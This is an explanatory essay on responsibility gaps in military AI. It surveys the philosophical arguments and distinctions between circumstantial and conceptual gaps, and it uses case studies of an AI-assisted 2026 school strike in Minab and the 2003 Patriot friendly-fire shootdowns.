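# Circumstantial and conceptual responsibility gaps in military AI

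## What a responsibility gap is

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a harm calls for holding someone responsible, but there is nobody whom one could fittingly hold so. Philosophers and lawyers discuss such gaps in connection with companies, committees and self-driving cars, and with particular heat in connection with military AI. Some of the gaps are circumstantial: they would close if oversight, information, records or organisation improved, with the autonomy of the weapon left as it is. Others, if they exist, are conceptual, and would remain however well an army arranged all of that. (The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu drew a related distinction in 2016, but put the line in another place.)

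In the standard example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone comes upon a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, misidentifies them as legitimate targets, and bombs them. This version comes from Himmelreich (2019), *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, which argues that the case leaves no gap. In the older version, from Sparrow (2007), *Killer Robots*, the machine bombs the column knowing that the soldiers have surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or to frighten other enemy troops. Himmelreich calls the first failure an error of belief and the second an error of intent. The error of belief requires much less speculation about future technology, since any software that classifies images will sometimes misclassify them.

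### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. The US Department of Defense has used nearly this definition since 2012. Its original wording referred to intervention "by a human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision drops the word "human" but otherwise keeps the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of governmental experts that negotiates on lethal autonomous weapons, provisionally uses similar language, describing a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

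Writers often sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, a person picks the target and authorises the strike, as the crews of remotely piloted drones do. With a human on the loop, the system can find and strike targets unaided while a person watches and can call it off. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the individual strike. The drone in the surrendering column example is of this last kind. Himmelreich observes that if a person had looked at the column and decided to bomb it, that person would likely be responsible.

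These labels are informal. Shortly before the 2023 revision, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in US defence policy. Read literally, the official definition also covers weapons with a human on the loop, because the supervisor can intervene but does not have to.

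It is uncertain whether a fully autonomous weapon has already attacked people. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, cites a UN panel's report that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to an operator.

The question of responsibility also arises with military AI systems that only recommend targets and leave the decision to a person. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display shows other aircraft as icons, which software marks as friend or foe by interpreting the radar data. The pilot decides whether to shoot but relies on the software for nearly all the information behind that decision. If an icon is wrong, it is no longer obvious that the pilot is to blame for shooting.

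### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about the drone can misunderstand each other because "responsible" has several meanings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* separates three of them with the story of a scientist who drops a glass tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she is causally responsible for the deaths because she brought them about. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, and others may rightly condemn or punish her. Her duty to check the tubes for cracks is a role responsibility, which comes with her job even if nothing ever breaks. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds legal liability, which concerns the sanctions or costs the law can impose, even without moral fault.

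*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and human-AI military teams, presents such senses of responsibility as questions, and each has a different answer in the drone case. What made this happen? The drone, the commander's order and the programmers' work all did, so all three are causally responsible. Whose duty was it to do something about it? The commander had a duty to supervise the mission, and the programmers had a duty to test the software. Who is liable? The state that sent the drone may be, and it could owe the families compensation even if all its people behaved well. Who is accountable? This question is about moral responsibility, meaning who can fittingly be blamed for the deaths, and the answer may be nobody.

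Moral responsibility has more than one aspect. A commander may be answerable, in that she owes the families an explanation and perhaps an apology, without being blameworthy. When Himmelreich denies that the drone case leaves a gap, he counts answerability as a form of responsibility and leaves open when the commander would also deserve blame. Someone who uses "responsibility" to mean accountability can therefore accept most of his argument and still think that there is a gap.

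### The conditions of moral responsibility

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes as fairly uncontroversial the view that a person is morally responsible for a harm if four conditions hold. She must be the right kind of agent, able to reason and to understand how others react to what she does. She must have contributed causally to the harm, though she need not be its main cause. She must have had control over what happened, and she must have known what she was doing.

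Porter borrows the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between two ways of failing these conditions. Anyone or anything that lacks agency or played no causal part is exempt and was never a candidate for blame. Someone who lacked control or knowledge is a candidate but has an excuse, unless the lack was due to recklessness or negligence. The argument for a gap is that the machine is exempt and the humans have an excuse. The conditions apply to the misidentified column roughly as follows.

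| | Programmer | Commander | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | yes | yes | not of the right kind |
| Causal contribution | yes | yes | yes |
| Control over this bombing | doubtful | doubtful | moot without agency |
| Knowledge | of possible errors at most | of the risk, not of this strike | moot without agency |

The programmers finished their work long before the mission and had no say in where the drone would fly. Sparrow would blame them if they had been negligent. If they were careful, and the manufacturer told the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, he thinks responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway.

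The commander is a better candidate, because she could have kept the drone on the ground. But she did not determine that it would strike this column, since in similar situations the same order might have led it to strike another target, or none. Himmelreich grants this but replies that she did control whether anyone was put at risk. Her knowledge is less in doubt than her control. Anybody can foresee, he argues, that a weapon will sometimes mistake an illegitimate target for a legitimate one, and she should be able to learn from testing how often to expect it. Even Sparrow, who argues that growing autonomy removes every candidate in turn, does not think that unpredictability alone excuses a commander. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible for the decision to fire. Whether the commander is responsible therefore depends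 mainly on her control, and on whether control over a risk is enough.

Himmelreich calls the drone a "merely minimal" agent, one that can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible for its actions. Some will object to saying that a drone has beliefs, but this matters little here because hardly anyone in the debate proposes to blame existing drones.

### Matthias and the learning machine

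The term goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is about learning machines in general and hardly discusses weapons. It mentions missile targeting systems once, alongside space vehicles and electronic pets.

He starts from the ordinary rule for machines. The operator is responsible for the consequences of using a machine as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. The rule is fair because the operator can learn what the machine will do from the manual (or, with candles, from common knowledge) and act accordingly, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator along with that information.

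Machines that learn interrupt this handover. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores a video image of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, then uses these records to steer over similar ground. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the rover based its decision on data it collected only after landing.

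He argues from cases like this that the makers and operators of learning machines are "in principle" unable to predict what the machines will do. A neural network contains no list of rules that an engineer could read and correct. A system that uses reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, often while already in use, so it keeps changing and has to make errors to improve. He thinks statistics do not help, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum does not guarantee that a particular lift won't strand its passenger. If control requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing in the light of them, people who cannot predict a machine's actions do not have enough control over them. He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions "nobody has enough control" to take on the responsibility, and that it would be unjust to assign it to anyone. He does not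 think society could realistically give up such machines.

The argument's weak point is the step from prediction to control. The artillery officer cannot predict where a given shell will land either, and if people can be responsible for taking a known risk, then a measured failure rate is relevant to their responsibility. The claim about prediction also depends on how engineers build the machine. The description of the rover fits a drone that keeps learning in the field, but not one whose recognition software stays fixed after testing. The fixed network may be just as hard to interpret, but buyers can test the same software that will fly. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the gap look wider than it needs to be, since legislators can make a manufacturer or a state liable without finding anyone at fault.

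### Which harms leave a gap

Many harms are nobody's fault, and people don't find that troubling. Matthias gives the example of a rover, controlled remotely from Earth, that falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, makes the same point about a storm that destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions. He defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we should assign according to robust intuitions and the responsibility we can assign under the leading theories.

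Himmelreich offers a more exact definition, on which there is a responsibility gap if and only if a merely minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same thing would be responsible for it. The last condition excludes cases in which a human would also have an excuse, such as an honest and reasonable mistake. If smoke hid the white flags from everybody, a human pilot who bombed the surrendering column in the drone's place would not be responsible either, and the deaths would be a familiar kind of accident of war. The drone case is a candidate for a gap only if a competent soldier would have recognised the surrender.

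Not knowing who is responsible is different, at least in principle, from a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares it to stepping in chewing gum when the person who dropped it deserves a reprimand but is long gone. Real disasters are harder to classify. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. According to the chapter, several people were morally responsible, and the only difficulty is working out their shares, which is known as the problem of many hands. Da Silva, who takes the case from the philosopher Philip Pettit, lists it among the standard examples of a gap, because the fault of the individuals seemed too small for what had happened. Cases with lost military records are also hard to classify. An officer may be to blame for a strike although, without the records, nobody could fittingly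 blame him. Whether that is a gap depends on whether one defines gaps by who is responsible or by whom one can fittingly hold responsible. The second definition is wider and suits inquiries into real strikes better.

Most of the philosophical dispute sets such complications aside and concerns what writers call hard cases, in which a wrongful harm occurs but no human acted with intent, recklessness or negligence. In an easy case, someone misused the weapon. For example, an engineer programmed it to attack civilians, or a commander sent it against troops who she knew had surrendered. Each used the weapon to commit a crime, and its autonomy is no excuse. A commander who carelessly ignored a warning about the software is also to blame for doing so. The drone case is hard only if the software passed proper tests, the commander knew the error rate and had good reason to accept it, and nobody overlooked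 a sign of trouble.

Sceptics and believers in responsibility gaps can agree about easy cases, so those cases don't show which side is right. Porter, who thinks humans remain responsible, limits her thesis to unforeseen harms because the argument for gaps is strongest there.

It is much less clear how often hard cases occur. Investigators who look closely at a bad strike may well find a skipped test or a hasty approval, which would make the case an easy one. But a case can also be hard because of the way an army has organised the work. For example, the drone might have had a supervisor with only a few seconds and a blurred image in which to stop the attack. If he was not negligent, and the officers who designed the procedure had no reason to expect the problem, then nobody is to blame, although someone could have been if the supervisor had had more time and a better image. It is harder to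 say whether any gap would remain once an army had made every improvement of that sort.

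## Two ways of separating circumstantial from conceptual gaps

Whether a gap would survive every improvement depends partly on what counts as an improvement. An army could give the drone's supervisor more time and a sharper image, or it could ground the drone and send a pilot. In a 2016 book chapter, Hin-Yan Liu distinguished a "circumstantial" from a "conceptual" responsibility problem. Under that distinction, both measures are changes of circumstance. Other writers make a similar distinction but assume that autonomous weapons will be used, so the gap that a weapon's autonomy supposedly creates is circumstantial for Liu and conceptual, or nearly so, for them.

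### Liu's two problems

Liu calls this kind of autonomy discretionary autonomy, meaning a system's ability to choose among several possible outputs and act on its choice without human direction. The drone has it because it sorts what its cameras show into targets and non-targets and acts on the result, whereas a landmine has only one response to a footstep. A surveillance drone that turns its cameras from one valley to another also exercises discretion, even though it fires no shot, and people in the valley it stops watching may die because they get no warning.

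Liu's circumstantial problem is that this autonomy breaks the chain of causality between human beings and the harm. When a pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering, he is the direct perpetrator and the obvious person to put on trial. An autonomous weapon that takes his place cannot bear responsibility. The commander's order is still among the causes of the deaths, so by a broken chain Liu may mean something closer to the way lawyers treat an intervening decision. If someone lends a neighbour a knife and the neighbour decides to stab a visitor to death, the lender contributed to the death, but the neighbour gets the blame because his decision came in between. The drone's decision also comes between the commander's order and the deaths, but the drone cannot be blamed.

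Liu considers two basic solutions. One is to hold the machine responsible, which seems to entail impunity. The other is to attribute responsibility to the people nearest the weapon, which risks making them scapegoats. He finds neither satisfactory, so he concludes that legal doctrine has to change to accommodate autonomous weapons.

The objection about impunity is hard to reject, at least for existing machines. The objection about scapegoats is weaker, because it assumes that the people nearest the weapon do not deserve the blame. If Himmelreich is right that a commander is responsible for a risk she knowingly imposes, then holding her responsible for that risk does not make her a scapegoat. Both ways of assigning responsibility also place it on an individual, human or artificial. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023), a survey of the debate, lists collective responsibility as a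 further option, which would place it on a group such as an army or a state.

Liu's conceptual problem has a different origin. He thinks it arises when people conflate the causal and role senses of "responsible" or substitute one for the other. Autonomous weapons only reveal this problem, which was already in the concept of responsibility. Liu writes that such issues "remain unchanged with alterations in practice".

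Suppose parliament makes whoever commands an autonomous weapon criminally responsible for everything it does. Courts could then convict someone for the bombing of the column, which would solve the circumstantial problem in law. But they would convict the commander because she held the post, even though she did all that it required and the drone picked the target. The law substitutes her duties for the causal link that prosecutors would have had to prove against a pilot. The same substitution happens when a hospital director takes the blame for a surgeon's slip, with no autonomous machine involved. Seen this way, it makes sense that Liu regards solving the circumstantial problem as necessary but not sufficient. He also claims that the literature had until then addressed only that problem.

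The confusion may not always produce a gap. Someone who confuses the two senses may also blame a commander who deserves no blame, which hides the lack of a culprit rather than causing it.

### Repairable practice and machine decisions

Other writers ask, in effect, whether an army could close the gap by changing how it uses its autonomous weapons, without giving them up. Oimann describes a group of authors who treat the gap as "a purely empirical problem". They think the problem is a lack of transparency, which is solved once engineers can open the black box and identify every link between cause and effect. She cites Dan Saxon, who suggests that the recording systems on autonomous drones may even make individual criminal responsibility easier to establish.

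Oimann replies that this confuses moral responsibility with causality. If the drone's perfect log showed that the software mistook raised arms for raised rifles, investigators would know why the drone bombed the column, but more data of the same kind wouldn't settle whether anybody deserves blame for it. Her objection is sound for hard cases. In other investigations, though, the log might show that somebody ignored a warning, in which case only information was missing.

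She adds an argument that weighs against Liu's description of a broken chain. An officer who gives a subordinate some discretion has a looser causal connection to the result than one who dictates every step, but in ordinary hierarchies moral responsibility still passes up the chain of command. So a weaker causal link does not by itself reduce anyone's responsibility. The comparison is limited because the subordinate, unlike the drone, is a responsible person who can still answer for his own choices if the officer has a good excuse.

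Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish "epistemic obstacles" from a "deeper problem". The epistemic obstacles are opaque algorithms and a complicated division of labour, which make it hard to find out whom to blame. The deeper problem, which they present and then reject, is that an autonomous machine has no operator who is causally involved in its wrongdoing, so there seems to be nobody to blame.

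Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, uses the word "conceptual" differently from Liu. The paper's example starts from a real mission in Afghanistan, in which a small girl working as a Taliban scout spotted a sniper team led by Paul Scharre and radioed its position. According to Scharre, nobody on the team suggested shooting her. Goetze then imagines a squadron of autonomous drones that mistakes a mountain village for an insurgent compound and fires on an innocent girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The developers can say that they did not intend this and point to the politicians who authorised the purchase, the officers who ordered the drones' use or the soldiers who switched them on. Any of these people can likewise point to someone else.

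Goetze therefore holds that it is unclear "at a conceptual level" who is morally responsible, and that new liability laws or enforceable professional standards would only work around the difficulty. But Goetze attributes this difficulty to the causal distance between developers and outcomes, the dilution of agency in large teams, and the impossibility of fully predicting what the system will do. Much of this is what Liu calls circumstantial.

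The labels are not standard, so a reader has to check what each author means by them. They also don't exactly match the distinction between gaps that can be closed and gaps that can't. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which presents an impossibility theorem about governing groups of humans and AI agents, counts Matthias among the "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be resolved. Oimann puts Sparrow in the same camp.

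A conceptual gap need not be permanent, however. One proposed solution that Oimann reviews is for people to agree in advance, after informed consent, to hold themselves responsible for what a military robot does. If this works, it closes a gap that no amount of training or record-keeping could close, without making the robot less autonomous.

The problem of many hands is hard to classify as either circumstantial or conceptual. People often treat it as a practical problem, to be solved by examining who was competent to do what and dividing the blame accordingly. Oimann argues that it is fundamentally normative, because even perfect knowledge of everyone's causal contribution might not make it fair to blame any member for what the group did. She still distinguishes it from a responsibility gap, because the group remains responsible.

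### One gap, two labels

The two distinctions differ in how they classify a gap that results from the weapon's autonomy alone. An army might test the software properly, train the supervisor, give him enough time and keep every record, and the drone might still bomb the column. For Liu, any gap that results is circumstantial, because it comes from using a machine instead of a soldier and would disappear if the army went back to pilots. For someone who takes the drone's use as given, the gap is conceptual, because no further improvement to the arrangements around the drone would make someone responsible for the deaths.

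Neither Liu nor the other authors compare their distinctions in this way, so this explanation is an interpretation. They disagree about whether to treat the decision to use autonomous weapons as a circumstance that can vary. Liu does, and asks which gaps would remain if that decision changed. The others hold it fixed and ask which gaps would remain if everything around the weapon improved.

Complaints about a noisy motorbike have the same structure. A mechanic can mend the silencer, but burning petrol will still make some noise. Whether that noise counts as avoidable depends on whether the rider would consider an electric motor. Two riders who disagree about this can still agree on every fact about the engine, just as Liu can agree with the other writers about what happened to the column.

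| Source of the gap | Liu's label | Label if the army keeps the weapon | What would remove the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical failure, such as hurried oversight or lost records | circumstantial, by extension | circumstantial | more time, better information, complete records, clearer organisation |
| Machine autonomy | circumstantial | conceptual | giving up the weapon's autonomy, or finding a new and fair way to assign responsibility |
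| Confusion in the concept | conceptual | conceptual | a clearer account of how the senses of "responsible" relate |

Liu defines his circumstantial problem by the weapon's autonomy, so failures such as lost records or tired supervisors are circumstantial only "by extension." They still belong in that category because they would change if practices changed.

From here on, this report uses "circumstantial gap" and "conceptual gap" in the sense that takes the weapon's use as given, except where it attributes the terms to Liu. This sense suits an army that already has autonomous weapons and wants to know whether better practice will be enough. Its drawback is that it groups gaps caused by the machine with gaps caused by muddled concepts, which Liu mainly wanted to keep apart. Getting rid of the machine would remove only the first kind.

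It can also be hard to hold the weapon's autonomy fixed, because autonomy comes in degrees. Giving a supervisor thirty seconds instead of five to call off a strike leaves the drone able to find and attack targets unaided, so if the extra time closes the gap, the gap was circumstantial. Requiring the supervisor to approve every strike takes the final choice away from the drone. If only that closes the gap, the gap depended on the drone's discretion. An order that keeps the drone away from places where soldiers are likely to surrender is harder to classify, because the drone still chooses its targets but has fewer to choose from.

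### Four forms of missing responsibility

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci 2021) sorts gaps by the form of responsibility that is missing. In a culpability gap, nobody can legitimately be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an opaque system. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision, for instance because discretion has moved to data analysts at a private contractor. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use an AI system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it from doing harm.

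All four could arise in the bombing of the column. The families find nobody to blame. The commander cannot tell a fellow officer why the drone struck. The ministry cannot explain the strike to parliament because the contractor keeps the software's details secret. The engineers may never have discussed how the drone would treat surrendering soldiers.

Of the four gaps, the culpability gap is closest to a responsibility gap as defined at the outset, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it is the one Matthias described. It can have circumstantial and conceptual sources at once. Their example is an assisted car whose software comes from several companies and uses data from many other drivers, while separate agencies handle standards, traffic and licensing. Some of the difficulty in blaming anyone for a crash comes from the number of participants, and better organisation could reduce it. Some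 arises because the car's behaviour may change from one second to the next as it processes new data, which is closer to the alleged effect of autonomy.

They deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. They argue that bureaucracies and companies could produce one long before, through the problem of many hands. This conflicts with Oimann's view that the company or bureaucracy is responsible in such cases.

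The two accountability gaps look mostly circumstantial. A ministry can include a right of inspection in its contracts, and engineers can build systems that are easier to explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that explainable software is not enough, because people also need incentives to give explanations and institutions in which to give them. But an army can change those incentives and institutions too. Part of the moral accountability gap would be conceptual only if some systems had to remain inexplicable to work at all.

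An active responsibility gap can exist before anyone comes to harm, so it is not a responsibility gap in the sense used here. It may even give the families someone to blame. If the engineers should have asked how the drone would treat surrendering soldiers and didn't, they were negligent. Their failure starts to look excusable only if, for example, nobody had taught them to ask or their employer gave them no chance to.

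### Proposals to replace the concept

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that there are any responsibility gaps to sort. On their definition, a gap exists if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, even though no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that these two conditions contradict each other:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
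3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it.

So no case can meet both conditions, and the concept is incoherent. But the principle in the second step, "reason implies can", is open to doubt. A man who has gambled away his savings seems to have a reason to repay a friend even though he can't. And even if the principle holds, it only undermines definitions that require blame to be fitting. The bombing might "call for" a responsible person in the weaker sense that the families reasonably look for one, even if there is no reason to blame anybody. Someone who defends the concept this way still has to explain what this weaker sense is and why it matters when nobody fits it.

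They also explain why gaps seem real. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already argued that the harms in question are either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but he is to blame for getting into the car. In the later paper they extend this to a factory where a machine injures a worker. The machine's operators have an excuse because installing the safety measures was the job of safety officers and managers, who are to blame unless they have an excuse of their own.

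The same paper objects to definitions like Himmelreich's, which ask whether a human would have been responsible for doing what the machine did. Since the machine is not a moral agent, a young child is a better comparison, and nobody finds it troubling that a young child is not blameworthy. The comparison has limits, though, because if an army sent a child to pick targets, people would ask who had sent him. That question fits the idea of indirect blame well, but it also shows why the child's innocence would not settle whether anyone was to blame.

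Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is what they call a control gap. An agent has a control gap when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drone lacks this ability, so its makers should build it to behave as if it had it. An agent's control falls short if it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type. A drunk driver therefore has a control gap, but a careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, since we forgive some weaknesses as part of being human. Those who design, make and regulate machines have the duty to close control gaps in them.

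On this account, if the drone attacks surrendering soldiers more often than is acceptable, it has a control gap, and there is a good chance that somebody is to blame for building or approving it. If it meets the standard but still bombs the surrendering column, there is no control gap and the deaths are a blameless accident. Others see a conceptual gap in this second case, and classifying the deaths as an accident doesn't show that the families have nothing left to ask for. The classification also depends heavily on who sets the acceptable level of risk, and for whom.

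In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes to revise the concept of a responsibility gap instead of dropping it. He calls the current concept "defective" and would divide it into two more precise ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment concerns the distribution of control.

A circumstantial responsibility gap need not be an epistemic one, though lost records could cause both. In the case of the supervisor who had only a few seconds and a blurred image, investigators may know every fact about him and the officers who designed the procedure, and still find nobody to blame. The gap is circumstantial because more time would have closed it, but it isn't epistemic, since there is no culprit to identify. It looks more like a control misalignment, because the supervisor had too little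 control for the task.

A control misalignment can be either circumstantial or conceptual. Sometimes the army could correct it with a better procedure, and sometimes only by taking decisions back from the machine. The proposal has no obvious place for a conceptual gap in the strict sense, which would be a case where investigators know everything, control was where it should have been, and the victims' families are still right to demand that somebody answer for the deaths.

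## How oversight, time pressure and opacity produce a gap

NATO doctrine divides an air strike into six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance, staff develop targets, analysts work out which weapons would suit those targets, the commander decides and assigns forces, crews plan and fly the mission, and staff assess the result. If something goes wrong, an inquiry may follow. Ordinary shortcomings during this process can leave people without the knowledge or control that blame requires.

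Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that any analysis of human control over autonomous weapons should start from these targeting practices. In a conventional F-16 strike on a target planned in advance, for example, intelligence analysts decide that a building is a military objective, other specialists estimate how many civilians the blast might kill, and a commander approves the file. Planners choose the bomb and supply the coordinates. If the bomb steers by satellite, the pilot can release it through cloud without seeing the building. The pilot can still abort the mission, but is unlikely to notice a reason to do so.

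If the building turns out to be a clinic, the pilot has a good excuse, even though she dropped the bomb and no autonomous weapon was involved. Her excuse alone does not leave a responsibility gap, because blame can pass to an analyst who misread the pictures or a commander who approved the target on weak evidence. A gap becomes possible when the work is so divided that nobody has both enough knowledge and enough control at the same time.

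| Stage | What can go wrong | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the target | one office holds a warning that another needs | knowledge |
| Preparing the system and crew | settings or training do not fit the theatre of war | knowledge |
| Approving or firing | too little time, or no view of the software's grounds | control and knowledge |
| Inquiry | missing or secret records | proof of who was responsible |

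Missing records do not change who is to blame, only whether anyone can show it.

### Target development and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, the US military hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with Tomahawk cruise missiles. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people were killed, including over 100 children under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Later reports give somewhat different figures. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had been inside its perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

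US planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. It uses Anthropic's Claude model to help rank the targets. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Minab strike by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so the details come from officials who spoke to reporters.

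By their account, the military had the information it needed. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but nobody had linked the tool to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

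The pace of the campaign made a late correction less likely. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff. Some personnel at US Central Command expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises the Bloomberg report. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying such deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

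The people who used Maven apparently expected it to catch stale data, while its maker considered the data someone else's job. Both could have reasoned sensibly from what they believed about each other, and the school would still have stayed on the list. Whoever approved the strike apparently lacked the analyst's knowledge, and the analyst had no say in the decision.

Someone may still be to blame. US doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone initiated it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. If someone skipped it, Minab may well be a straightforward case of negligence. The US Government Accountability Office had also criticised the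 database in 2020, so the officials who left it in that state had a warning.

AI's role in the strike remains disputed. In March, former military officials blamed "humans — not AI" and pointed to stale data that people had curated. EconoTimes repeats a later Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack. The failures that officials describe are circumstantial, because a link between two databases might have prevented the strike without any change to what Maven was allowed to decide.

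A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The United States denies this, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Even if the mission is right about the United States, its finding doesn't identify the person who deserves blame.

### One minute to decide: the Patriot shootdowns

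The inquiries into two accidents in 2003 give a much fuller picture of what happens at the moment of firing. Late on 22 March, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air defence system whose software tracks and classifies flying objects while a crew supervises. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery.

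The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the eight contributory factors that the British board of inquiry listed. Engineers had given the software very broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though the known threat from Iraq was much narrower. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met those criteria. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's encrypted "friend or foe" signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used because nobody had loaded it.

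The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and so lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but it means that the battery was cut off, not that the machine decided alone.)

The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had received little training in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have held fire, but all the information they had suggested that doing so would get them killed.

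US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. A British minister told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Hansard, 2004). That may be true, but it concerns causal responsibility. Even if eight causes combined to bring down the aircraft, somebody may still have been careless about one of them.

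On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to his carrier. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement between several people adds little assurance if they all rely on the same tracks and the same software. The investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary gave no further detail, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The violation may make responsibility for this second shootdown easy to assign, depending on what it was and whether it affected the outcome.

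### What people knew before the war

If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is excused, the question of responsibility moves to the people who designed, tested and fielded the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the trouble to years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the information was never added to the operators' training or procedures. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

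Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, as they had largely done what their training and the culture around Patriot encouraged. The crew's job had also changed gradually over about 25 years. As engineers automated more functions, people who had operated the system by hand became its supervisors, but the Army did not adapt its training, staffing or procedures. When change is this slow, people may never face an obviously wrong decision, although a whole series of them could have asked where it was leading.

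Some of them had reason to ask, because the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in many training exercises before it did so in Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The board's task force said it remained "puzzled" why the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. This makes negligence a real possibility, even if it is spread over many offices. Hawley writes that users were not told about the misclassification problem or that, if they were, little effective action followed. Blame depends largely on which is true, because a commander who never heard about the test results may have an excuse that is not available to one who heard and did nothing.

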